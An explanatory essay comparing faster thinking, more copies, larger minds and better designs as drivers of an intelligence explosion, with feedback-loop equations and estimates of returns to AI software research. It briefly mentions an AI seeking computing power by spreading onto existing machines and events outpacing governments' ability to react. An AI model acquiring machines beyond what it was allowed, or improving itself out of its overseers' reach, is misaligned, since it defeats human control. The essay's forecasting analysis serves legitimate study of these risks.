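# Is an intelligence explosion best modelled as faster thinking, more thinking, or better-designed minds?

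## What an intelligence explosion is, and four ways to add thought

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that progress speeds up. AI research is skilled mental work. If AI systems could do it well, each improvement would make them better researchers, and they would find the next improvement sooner. The idea is about sixty years old, and people who take it seriously still disagree about whether the loop would accelerate or gradually stop, and how far it would go.

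Part of the disagreement arises because the early arguments mostly didn't specify how each generation of AI would improve on the one that built it. The new generation might think faster, contain more minds, have larger minds, or run on better algorithms. Any forecast has to assume some mixture of these, explicitly or implicitly.

### The argument and the gap in it

The statistician I. J. Good named the intelligence explosion and set out the argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably"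 follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good was partly answering people who saw no point in the project, such as B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man because human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but thought it "fairly probable" that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. He did not say what the extra money would buy. He also weighed the computer's speed, which he expected to reach perhaps a million times the brain's, against the brain's ability to do an enormous number of things at once. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel", but added that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain does. All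 of this concerns the first machine, and about its successors he wrote only "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The philosopher David Chalmers later turned Good's paragraph into numbered premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He imagines a machine that is more intelligent than its makers by some factor, which builds a second machine more intelligent than itself by at least the same factor, and so on. Each step assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. With a gain of 10% per generation, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also describes how diminishing returns could defeat the thesis, with a 10% gain yielding 5% at the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case, intelligence never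 rises more than about 21% above the starting point. He is still inclined to find the thesis plausible, because among humans a fairly small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average person, makes an enormous difference to what they design.

But measuring a percentage gain in intelligence requires a scale. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He suggests using only scales that match intuition, or replacing "intelligence" with a specific ability, such as programming, that helps to produce more of itself. A 10% increase in speed or in the number of machines has a clear meaning, but "10% better designed" has no agreed meaning.

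Chalmers stipulates that a machine that runs faster but is otherwise the same is no more intelligent. He therefore leaves speed out of the thesis, treating it as a separate "speed explosion" that might happen alongside, and mentions a "population explosion" of AI researchers in a footnote. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), however, he allows that speed and numbers alone might bring something close to superintelligence, even if algorithms were already near their limits. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so a few hundred people running 160 million times faster would fit the description, even if they had no better idea of how to think than the originals had. He leaves it as a matter of stipulation whether that counts as a gain in "intelligence". He also noted,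 with mild disappointment, that none of the 26 responses to his first paper had focused on the proportionality thesis.

One later critic, the philosopher David Thorstad, did take it up, arguing that intelligence has grown much less than in proportion to hardware. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Over the same period, exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. This is good evidence against a proportional return on hardware, but it provides little evidence about the return on a better algorithm or an abler designer. The thesis is hard to test because it does not specify the gain.

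In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how much further improvement a system gets by putting its improvements back to work, which he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The returns he has in mind are larger brains, faster brains or better mind designs, and he discusses brain size, speed and population under separate headings. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up. The economist Robin Hanson had modelled an economy that can run scanned human brains on computers and concluded that it might double in size every few months, but Yudkowsky points out that Hanson did not try to model a mind smarter than any existing human.

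### A research group changed in four ways

If ten researchers with a year to spend on a problem could think ten times faster, each would do ten years of work in that year. Speed here means the number of consecutive steps of thought that one mind completes per unit of outside time. If the group were instead copied to make a hundred researchers, each would still do one year of work. Copies are minds working at the same time, and adding them doesn't change any individual mind.

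A third way to add thought is to give each of the ten people a larger brain while keeping their pace and number the same. Size is the amount of computing machinery in one mind, measured in neurons for a brain and, for an AI system, in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the computation behind each step of thought. A fourth way is to replace the ten with abler people whose brains are no bigger or faster. Their advantage is mostly design, meaning a mind's algorithms and learned representations. The comparison is rough, since abler people may also have had better training.

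| Change to the group | Minds at work | Years of thought per mind | Total researcher-years | Inside each mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 | As before |
| Tenfold speed | 10 | 10 | 100 | Same steps, quicker |
| Tenfold copies | 100 | 1 | 100 | As before |
| Larger brains | 10 | 1 | 10 | More machinery |
| Abler people | 10 | 1 | 10 | Better algorithms |

A count of researcher-years treats a tenfold increase in speed the same as a tenfold increase in copies, and it leaves out any gain from a larger brain or a better mind. A forecaster who starts from this count has to add something for quality, which is how well one mind does a task given ordinary time. Better design raises quality, and larger size or more training can too, though size alone doesn't guarantee it. Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and remarked that perhaps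 some whales are ultraintelligent.

Of these options, only hiring is realistic for human researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in his book *Superintelligence* that the others are closer to ordinary engineering when the researchers are software. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of online reading-group notes from 2014 on the relevant chapter, lists the advantages he sees for digital minds: components ten million times faster than neurons, no skull to limit the number of components, duplication at will, and software that its makers can edit easily without destroying the original.

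Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. His "collective" form covers more than adding copies, because a collective can also improve by organising its members better. His "quality" form includes both size and design, which are useful to separate because a company can buy size, by buying chips, but somebody has to discover a better design.

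Bostrom also describes finished minds, whereas a model of the feedback loop has to specify what each round adds. He argues that any of his three forms could in time create the others, so all three could eventually do the same things. If he is right, the kind of gain that comes first affects the pace of events more than their outcome.

### Ten people for a year, or one person for ten

Work is parallel when several people can do its parts at the same time, as with marking a thousand exam scripts. It is serial when each step needs the result of the one before. A long proof in which each lemma suggests the next is mostly serial. Research projects mix the two, and a project's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of serial steps.

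A simple bound shows why this matters. Let *W* be the total work in a project and *D* its serial depth, both in months at an ordinary human pace. With *n* people who each work at *s* times that pace, the finishing time *T* obeys

$$T \ge \frac{\max(W/n,\; D)}{s}$$

Suppose a project contains ten years of work for one person (*W* = 120 months), including a five-year chain of steps that must be done in order (*D* = 60 months). One person at normal speed needs 120 months. Ten people need at least 60 months because they can't divide the chain among themselves, and a hundred people would need just as long. One person working at ten times normal speed needs 12 months. If the chain were only six months long, ten people at normal speed could also finish in 12 months.

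The bound overstates what the ten people can do, because it ignores the time they would lose to meetings, duplicated effort and explaining things to one another. In some tasks, extra people barely help. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person running at ten times the speed would do ten times sooner, and ten people searching side by side only a little sooner. It concludes that, in general, a comparably fast individual can do anything a group can do, at least as well. But it also raises the doubt that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches. A lone fast thinker would have to supply that variety by trying different approaches at different times.

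Experience also accumulates differently. One person who works on a problem for ten years gains ten years' knowledge of it, while ten people who work on it for one year gain a year's knowledge each and must pool it. A person sped up tenfold for a year is not quite the same as a person who works for ten ordinary years, because the sped-up person gets only one year's worth of deliveries, slow experiments and other people's discoveries.

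### Effective compute and what it can buy

Forecasters often measure AI progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company can double its effective compute by doubling its chips or by finding a way to do the same job with half the arithmetic.

Suppose a company can run 1,000 AI researchers at human pace, and its engineers find an algorithm that produces the same thinking for a tenth of the arithmetic. Effective compute for running them has gone up tenfold. Write *N* for the number of copies, *s* for the speed of each, and *c* for the computation behind one step of thought, measured by what the old algorithm would have needed. Then

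$$N \times s \times c = E$$

where *E* is effective compute, and the company may raise *N*, *s* and *c* in any combination that multiplies to ten. It can run 10,000 copies. It can keep 1,000 and run each of them up to ten times as fast, provided that arithmetic was what held up each step. It can keep the number and the pace and make each mind ten times larger, in the hope of higher quality. Or it can have twice the copies at five times the speed. The equation gives only the prices. What one larger mind is worth, next to ten of the old ones, depends on the work.

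A single discovery about design can give the company cheaper copies, faster minds or better ones, and the figure for effective compute will be the same in each case. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought estimates that software improvements might raise effective compute about a trillionfold before reaching physical limits. Forethought adds that, if past trends held, this would amount to roughly four jumps in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models. This estimate concerns the efficiency of training, so the gain is in the quality of the minds. A trillionfold gain in the efficiency of running a mind could instead allow a trillion times as many copies of a system no more capable than before.

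### Where the loop runs, and what is in dispute

Forethought's three types differ in where the feedback happens. In a software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and other software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model. In a chip-technology loop, they design better chips, and it takes many months to turn a new design into a usable stock. In a chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips, and new factories take years.

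Where the loop runs does not determine what each round delivers. A better chip may run one mind faster, or more minds on the same electricity. A new factory makes more chips of the same kind, which can run extra copies or larger minds but do little for a mind that already runs as fast as its chips allow. Better software can help with any of these. Two forecasters can therefore agree that the loop will run in software alone, with a new round every few months, and still disagree about what each round will deliver.

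Writers differ over which gain matters most. Some put speed first, since faster machines could design still faster ones at ever shorter intervals, until in theory the pace becomes infinite within a finite time. Others start with the number of researchers and use an equation for how quickly ideas accumulate as that number grows. Yudkowsky stresses that people have made all their progress without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms of their neural circuits, and he expects an AI that can do those things to improve much more steeply than human history would suggest. On that view, a model that only speeds up or multiplies today's researchers may leave out the most important source of improvement. Many forecasters reply that speed, numbers and quality can all be converted into a single quantity of research effort, so that a better mind counts as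 some number of ordinary ones. The two sides disagree about whether such a number exists for the problems that matter, and whether it stays the same from one problem to the next.

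## The case that faster thinking drives it

Speed is the simplest of the four kinds of gain to model mathematically. If researchers run on computers and their research makes computers faster, each advance brings the next one sooner, and under strong assumptions an unlimited number of advances fits into a few years. The case for speed doesn't depend entirely on those assumptions, because much research has to be done one step after another.

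### From Solomonoff's equations to a finite date

The calculation goes back to Ray Solomonoff, a physicist by training who worked on machine learning. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a time when a machine could do computer science about as well as a person. On his figures, human computer scientists halved the cost of computing every four years. He assumed that the cost would fall faster in proportion to the number of scientists, human or artificial. Let *c* be the size of that community, with the human one counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending on machine scientists. Then

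$$\frac{dc}{dt} = R\,x, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c$$

where *A* = 0.173 per year, the value at which the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Together the two equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A}{2}\,(c^2 - 1) + R$$

Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive *R*. If a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community at the starting price, that date is about eleven years away. It is about four and a half years away with ten times the spending, and about twenty-one and a half with a tenth. Solomonoff remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold community within the eleven years. In his equation, the community grows from a hundredfold to infinity in the last six weeks.

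In these equations, the number of machine scientists grows but each one thinks at the same speed, and Solomonoff assumed that doubling their number would double progress. Later writers retell the argument as one about speed. In the philosopher Toby Ord's version, from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the digital researchers run twice as fast after each doubling of computing speed, so the doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and all finish within four years. This strengthens the argument, because it is doubtful that a second scientist would double progress, but a scientist running at twice the speed finishes a given piece of thinking in half the time.

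Yudkowsky was asking about this at seventeen. His essay *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001) opens with the question of what happens to the doubling of computing speed every two years once the researchers are AIs running on computers. In the next lines, which Papworth (2005) quoted in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the two years become two years of work, and then two subjective years of work. Chalmers later called this process a speed explosion.

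Suppose that each doubling of speed takes 18 months of the researchers' own time. The first takes 18 months by the outside calendar too. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months, the third 4.5, and the total is

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \cdots = \frac{18}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 36 \text{ months}$$

| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Outside time it takes | Outside time since the start |
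|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2nd | 2 | 9 months | 27 months |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.5 months | 31.5 months |
| 10th | 512 | 26 hours | 36 months less 26 hours |
| 20th | 524,288 | 90 seconds | 36 months less 90 seconds |

Yudkowsky's blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) does the same thing with a differential equation. Let *y* be the subjective time that has passed. In the ordinary world, computing speed is some function *R*(*y*) of the time researchers have spent on it. When the researchers run on the computers, the speed is also the rate at which their subjective time passes, so

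$$\frac{dy}{dt} = R(y)$$

With a doubling every 18 subjective months, *R*(*y*) is 2 to the power *y*/18, and *y* becomes infinite after 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. This is less than 36 months because these researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately, while those in the table wait for a full doubling.

Both versions assume that doublings never get harder, but the argument still works if they get somewhat harder. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much thought as the last, an infinite series of doublings still finishes in 72 months. If each takes twice as much thought, the extra speed exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and a doubling arrives every 18 months forever. If each takes more than twice as much, every doubling takes longer than the last.

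The argument also assumes that the researchers never wait on the outside world. Yudkowsky had to suppose that robots would improve as quickly as chips, so that the researchers' hands and instruments would keep up with their thinking. It also assumes that there is no physical limit to their speed. Yudkowsky did not believe the speed would become infinite, since known physics rules out infinite computation in a finite time. But a limit need not come early. If the doublings stopped after the twentieth, three years in, the researchers would still be running a million times faster than at the start.

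A temporary obstacle would cause a shorter delay if researchers were thinking faster. Yudkowsky imagines chips stagnating for ten years before somebody finds the way forward. If the stall begins after eight doublings, the researchers still spend ten years of their own time on it, but only about two weeks pass in the outside world.

### Why the rounds themselves must get shorter

Ord's paper, which Forethought published, looks more closely at where the infinity comes from. It focuses on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. The usual differential equations leave this out because they have every improvement feed back instantly. Real improvements come in steps, because somebody has to train the next model or make the next chip before it can contribute.

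Continuous growth and growth in yearly steps can give enormously different results. Suppose a measure of ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. In continuous time it reaches infinity after exactly one year. In yearly steps it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. That is far faster than exponential growth, but the figure is finite at every date, as it would be under any rule that adds a finite amount each year.

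A process can reach infinity by a given date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then. Ord proves that a process reaches infinity in finite time if and only if its generation times add up to a finite total and its gains add up to an infinite one. The total time is finite if each generation takes half as long as the last, but not if the generation times fall to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, because that series grows without limit. Even enormous gains can't make up for an infinite total time. If the total time is finite, tiny gains are enough, and they can even shrink from round to round as long as their sum grows without limit.

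The speed model passes this test because faster researchers complete the next round sooner. Speeds don't need to grow exponentially. In Ord's account, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that machines would produce a vertical asymptote if the *n*th generation ran *n*² times as fast as the first, but *n* times as fast would not be enough. A loop that delivers only more copies or abler minds, with each round as long as the one before, cannot produce a vertical asymptote. So anyone who forecasts one has assumed, knowingly or not, that the rounds get shorter without limit.

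However, thinking is only part of each round. Suppose that each doubling in the table also needs three months of manufacturing that thinking cannot shorten. The tenth doubling then comes after about 66 months instead of about 36, and later doublings come about three months apart. Growth becomes an ordinary exponential, though speed still increases sixteenfold every year.

Ord considers a floor of this kind very likely. The loops he lists take anywhere from seconds, for rewriting the software tools around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to the machines that now print the most advanced chips. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He sketches a course in which progress speeds up while AI shortens the generation time, then continues at a steady, very high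 rate of growth, and finally levels off. Progress would no longer become infinite, but most of the danger would remain, since a constant tenfold speed-up would by itself bring a decade of progress every year.

### Time as a resource

Section 3.3 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* makes a case for speed that doesn't depend on any curve going vertical. Yudkowsky asks what separates the early twenty-first century from the eleventh, whose people had not imagined much of what we can now do. His answer is time, by which he means "the ability for events to happen one after another". Nobody could have invented the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and passed on the knowledge. He proposes "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name and treats it as an economic resource that a project can run short of however many people it employs.

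Yudkowsky offers Intel as evidence. The company could have doubled its research staff to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, at a painful but possible cost, and it didn't. He infers that Intel expected most of its future gains to come from discoveries that depend on earlier ones. If it had thought all the remaining discoveries were within reach at once, it would have hired more people to make them sooner. The inference is not secure, because Intel may have been waiting for other people's discoveries, as Carl Shulman pointed out when he commented on a draft.

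Brains can perform very few steps in sequence in a given time. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps. Neuroscientists call this the hundred-step rule. Billions of neurons may take part in each step, but they can't increase the number of steps in the sequence. An ordinary processor of 2013 could perform about a hundred trillion sequential operations in a day. By comparison, Yudkowsky calculates that if people had talked without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks.

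He acknowledges that a multiplication is a much smaller event than a remark, and we can't work out from the figures how many operations an AI needs for one useful thought. But they do show that computers could run chains of reasoning far too long for a brain. How much of that capacity an AI can use depends on its algorithms.

Another argument for speed comes from the history of science as a whole. Yudkowsky judges that the forty years after 1970 brought no more change than the forty years before, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists, and that "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". If the reason is that discoveries have to come in order, this strongly supports speed. But he thinks it more plausible that the fault lies in how human institutions allot money and attention within science. AI researchers might not share those faults. In that case, the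 poor return on additional human scientists is a weak guide to the return on additional copies of an AI, and the historical argument for speed is much weaker.

### One fast mind against many ordinary ones

The remaining argument does not rely on history. A mind that runs *k* times as fast as a person does the same number of steps of thought per day as *k* minds at ordinary speed. The fast mind can imitate the group by doing an hour of each member's thinking in turn, which takes one hour of outside time in total. The group cannot imitate the fast mind, because on a serial problem, where each step depends on the one before, *k* − 1 of its members have nothing to do.

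How much this matters depends on *k*. Suppose a project needs 100 years of thought, and its longest chain of dependent steps takes one year. Fifty researchers who waste no effort can finish it in two years, and so can one researcher at fifty times the speed. A thousand ordinary researchers still need a year, while one researcher at a thousand times the speed needs about five weeks. In general, speed gives faster results than copies once *k* exceeds the total work divided by the longest chain, which is 100 here. A laboratory that adds a few AI assistants may therefore see no difference between speed and copies, but the choice could greatly affect how long research takes when AI labour equals a million researchers.

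Copies also lose time to communication. Solomonoff's essay has a motto suggesting that two experts do better as one mind than as two people in a room. Two people can exchange only what they manage to put into words, whereas the parts of one machine can have access to everything in each other.

But one fast mind can match the variety of a group only if it can think in all the ways the group's members do. A mind that plays a thousand roles must also remember how far it got in each. A person run at a thousand times normal speed would live through a thousand years between birthdays, and would presumably forget most of them. Software can avoid this by saving and reloading the state of each role, but it is then hard to say whether it is one mind or a thousand minds taking turns on one fast machine. Neither a faster mind nor a larger group can shorten an experiment that takes three months to run.

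A more practical objection is that the argument compares equal amounts of thought, but faster thought may cost more than the same amount spread across copies, or be unavailable. Yudkowsky notes that the speed at which processors work through steps in sequence had risen little since 2004, despite Intel's new factories. If a company can buy a thousand times as many chips but no chip that is a thousand times as fast, it may only be able to run more copies, whatever the advantages of speed.

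How fast AI systems already think depends on the measure. Electronic components are far faster than neurons, but a large language model does a huge amount of arithmetic for every word, and it can't start on a word until it has produced the one before. Commercial models commonly write tens of words a second, and more on specialised chips. A person speaks two or three words a second, so the models are perhaps ten to fifty times faster at producing words. This is only a rough guide to the speed of thought, since a model may need many more or many fewer words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

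### What the sped-up researchers would notice

*Sustained Strong Recursion* describes a whole economy, including its customers and factories, that runs on the chips it makes. If this society were given chips from six doublings in the future, an outside observer would see it develop 64 times as fast. Its citizens might notice only that the planets moved more slowly across the sky. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter likewise argued in 2012 that when a society speeds up uniformly, nothing changes for the people inside it.

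These citizens experience no explosion. Each doubling of chip speed still takes them 18 months of work, and they never reach the date at which the outside curve becomes vertical, because an infinite amount of their own time lies before it. Since only their speed has changed, they make only discoveries that the same society would eventually have made at normal speed. People outside, however, would have to live through centuries of another society's inventions in a few months.

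The loop works this way only when the researchers themselves run on the chips, not when human engineers are given faster computers. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's staff had received machines from ten years in the future, the doubling time would have fallen from 18 months to perhaps 17. One commenter, who had worked in process engineering at Intel, disagreed strongly. He expected design cycles to become hundreds of times shorter, because the engineers' simulations were always short of computing power, although he assumed that developing new manufacturing processes would go no faster. The exchange suggests that tools alone can greatly speed up the computational parts of a project, but that the other parts limit how quickly the whole project can be finished.

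### Yudkowsky's change of mind

By the time of that post, Yudkowsky no longer thought the speed model described what would happen. He wrote that it was not "the tiniest bit realistic" and used it only as a simple illustration of feedback. He said it deals with minds that are "merely faster" and so avoids "the really difficult and interesting part of the problem", which is what smarter minds would do. He expected that somebody would soon try to make the uploaded researchers more intelligent, and that the researchers would then improve themselves further. The novelist Vernor Vinge had raised a related doubt when he asked what a dog's mind would achieve at very high speed.

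In 2013 Yudkowsky gave two further reasons to think that Moore's law would play little part in an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to bring larger returns than faster chips. He also expected an AI seeking more computing power to spread onto existing machines, because factories for new generations of chips take years to build. He thought it would turn to the factories only after it had run out of quicker ways to improve.

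Both reasons concern whether faster hardware drives the loop. Neither counts against the value of fast thinking, and Yudkowsky still expected "some sort of incredibly fast thinking" at some stage, mainly from better software. The first AI that people design will probably take many more steps in sequence than its problems require, and better algorithms could remove the excess, perhaps in a single large jump. Human thinking could also be faster. Yudkowsky guessed that the thoughts that changed his views between 1997 and 2013 would take about twenty days if he had them one after another. If so, a mind with human neurons that thought only those thoughts could have reached the same views nearly three hundred times as fast.

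The later view makes speed largely a product of design, and it also changes what a forecaster should watch. The old model needed one number, the time chips take to double their speed. Yudkowsky asks at what stage, and how quickly, an AI could produce the kind of technology that has taken civilisations centuries to develop. He also asks when events would begin to outpace governments, which take weeks or months to react, and then individual people, who need minutes or seconds.

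## The case that more researchers drive it

A company that doubles its stock of chips can run twice as many copies of its AI systems, even if it cannot make any of them think faster. This is one reason economists and forecasters usually model AI as a growing population of researchers. Another is that researchers are easy to count. Payrolls and author lists show roughly how many people worked in a field each year, but nobody kept a comparable record of how fast or how well they thought.

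Software is also easy to copy. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, a company can use the same chips to run many copies. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated that the chips needed to train a leading model of early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), estimate that one leading developer's computing power could now support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, provided that AI systems of expert ability cost about as much to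 run as today's systems.

That condition may not hold at first. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the computation needed would fall as software improved. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

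### From economic growth to software

Most of these forecasts use an equation from growth economics. During the twentieth century, the number of researchers grew exponentially while economic growth stayed roughly constant. The economist Charles Jones offered an explanation in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In his model, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so a steady rate of progress requires ever more researchers.

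Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues later measured this effect in several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. In a feedback loop where the chips did the research, the number of researchers would have grown much faster than the difficulty.

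Eth and Davidson apply this reasoning to AI software with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, an infinite series of doublings would finish within 8 months. As with speed, the break-even point comes when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

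The returns to software research, *r*, measure how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At break-even, *r* is 1. Once the series is well under way, it is about 0.6 in the slowing example and 1.7 in the accelerating one.

Economists have since extended the loop beyond software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research sectors improve one another and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

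### The growth equation

The toy example leaves out the waste that occurs when many researchers work at once, and the experiments they need to run. The full equation for the growth rate of software, *g*, includes both:

$$g = a\,(s\,N^{\lambda})^{\alpha}\;C^{\,1-\alpha}\;S^{-\beta}$$

*S* is the level of software. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies, or when some other improvement is equally useful. *N* is the number of copies doing research, *s* is their speed, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is a constant that sets the units.

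The other three symbols are exponents. The parallel penalty, λ, sets how much each added researcher counts when all of them work at the same time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a central value of 0.6, so doubling the number of copies produces about 1.5 times as much useful thinking. The exponent α is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. At Forethought's value of 0.5, doubling the useful thinking makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. At 0.25, each doubling of software slows further progress by about 16% if nothing else changes.

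The penalty for parallel work does not apply to speed in this equation. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* includes a comment explaining that if AI took over the coding that fills half of the research cycle, the same number of people would each work twice as fast, with no additional parallel work to penalise. With Forethought's values, doubling every researcher's speed raises the rate of progress by 41%, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 23%. Forethought is inconsistent, though, because its general equation applies λ to all research input, but its estimate of the first speed-up from automation applies λ only to copies, as here. The two versions give the same result when only the number of copies changes.

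One way to judge Forethought's values is to use the equation to estimate how much progress would slow with fewer or slower researchers. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. With Forethought's values, a tenfold cut in numbers halves the rate of progress, and a tenfold cut in speed reduces it by about two-thirds. If the cut in numbers would reduce the rate by more than half, that implies a higher λ or α.

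To close the loop, let the number of copies grow in proportion to *S*, while speed and experiment compute stay fixed. The growth rate then depends on software alone:

$$g \propto S^{\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

The time a doubling takes is inversely proportional to the growth rate. Each doubling therefore takes

$$2^{\,\beta-\lambda\alpha}$$

times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λα is greater than β, which is the same as saying that

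$$r = \frac{\lambda\alpha}{\beta} > 1$$

With Forethought's central values, λα is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2, so each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months and that full automation initially makes progress eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. The table shows the results for different parallel penalties, with α and β unchanged and no limit to how good software can become.

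| Parallel penalty λ | *r* | Each doubling's length relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All doublings finish after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no waste) | 2.0 | 0.84 | 2.3 days | 69 days |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 8 days | 11 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 11 days | Never |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.04 | 15 days | Never |

At *r* = 1.2, progress accelerates only slightly. Software efficiency has to double twenty times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles. Forethought also expects *r* to decline as software approaches its limits. Under Forethought's central values, progress speeds up at first, then begins to slow after efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

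The table may exaggerate the importance of λ, because nobody has measured β on its own. When a human workforce grows steadily, the equation implies that software eventually doubles *r* times for every doubling of the workforce. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio λα/β from historical data, but not λα or β separately. If *r* is 1.2 and λα is 0.15 instead of 0.3, β must also be half as large. The loop still accelerates, but its pace doubles after forty doublings of software instead of twenty.

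### How large r is

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from the research group Epoch AI, which compared improvements in algorithms with growth in the number of people working on them. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form. Headcount is an imperfect measure of effort, since the average researcher may have become better or worse over the period.

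Forethought starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and adjusts it for conditions after full automation. It doubles the figure to 2.8 because a more efficient training method can also produce a more capable model, then raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowers the figure to 3 because the stock of computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find the easy gains that used to come with each increase in hardware scale. Finally, it lowers the figure to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse before full automation arrives. Forethought gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance of an initial acceleration at about 60%.

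The largest single adjustment, the doubling for capability, reflects better minds rather than more of them, but it counts each better mind as some number of additional copies. An appendix to the same work leaves out these gains and considers only improvements that let more copies run on the same chips. Its estimate is 1 to 2, and Forethought concludes that the loop would still be fairly likely to accelerate.

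However, the appendix omits the reductions for fixed computing power and a fixed scale of hardware. If they apply in the same proportion, the range falls to about 0.4 to 0.8, and a loop that only added copies would slow down. The reductions might be smaller for this kind of work, which needs fewer giant experiments. Even so, the predicted acceleration seems to depend quite heavily on minds getting better, although the model represents them as more numerous.

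More recent estimates of *r* are still close to the threshold. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates the return on efficiency alone at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the model, efficiency gains act like growth in the number of AI researchers, and a separate variable represents the share of research tasks that AI can do. The loop accelerates only if both improve fast enough, which happens in 49% of the simulations.

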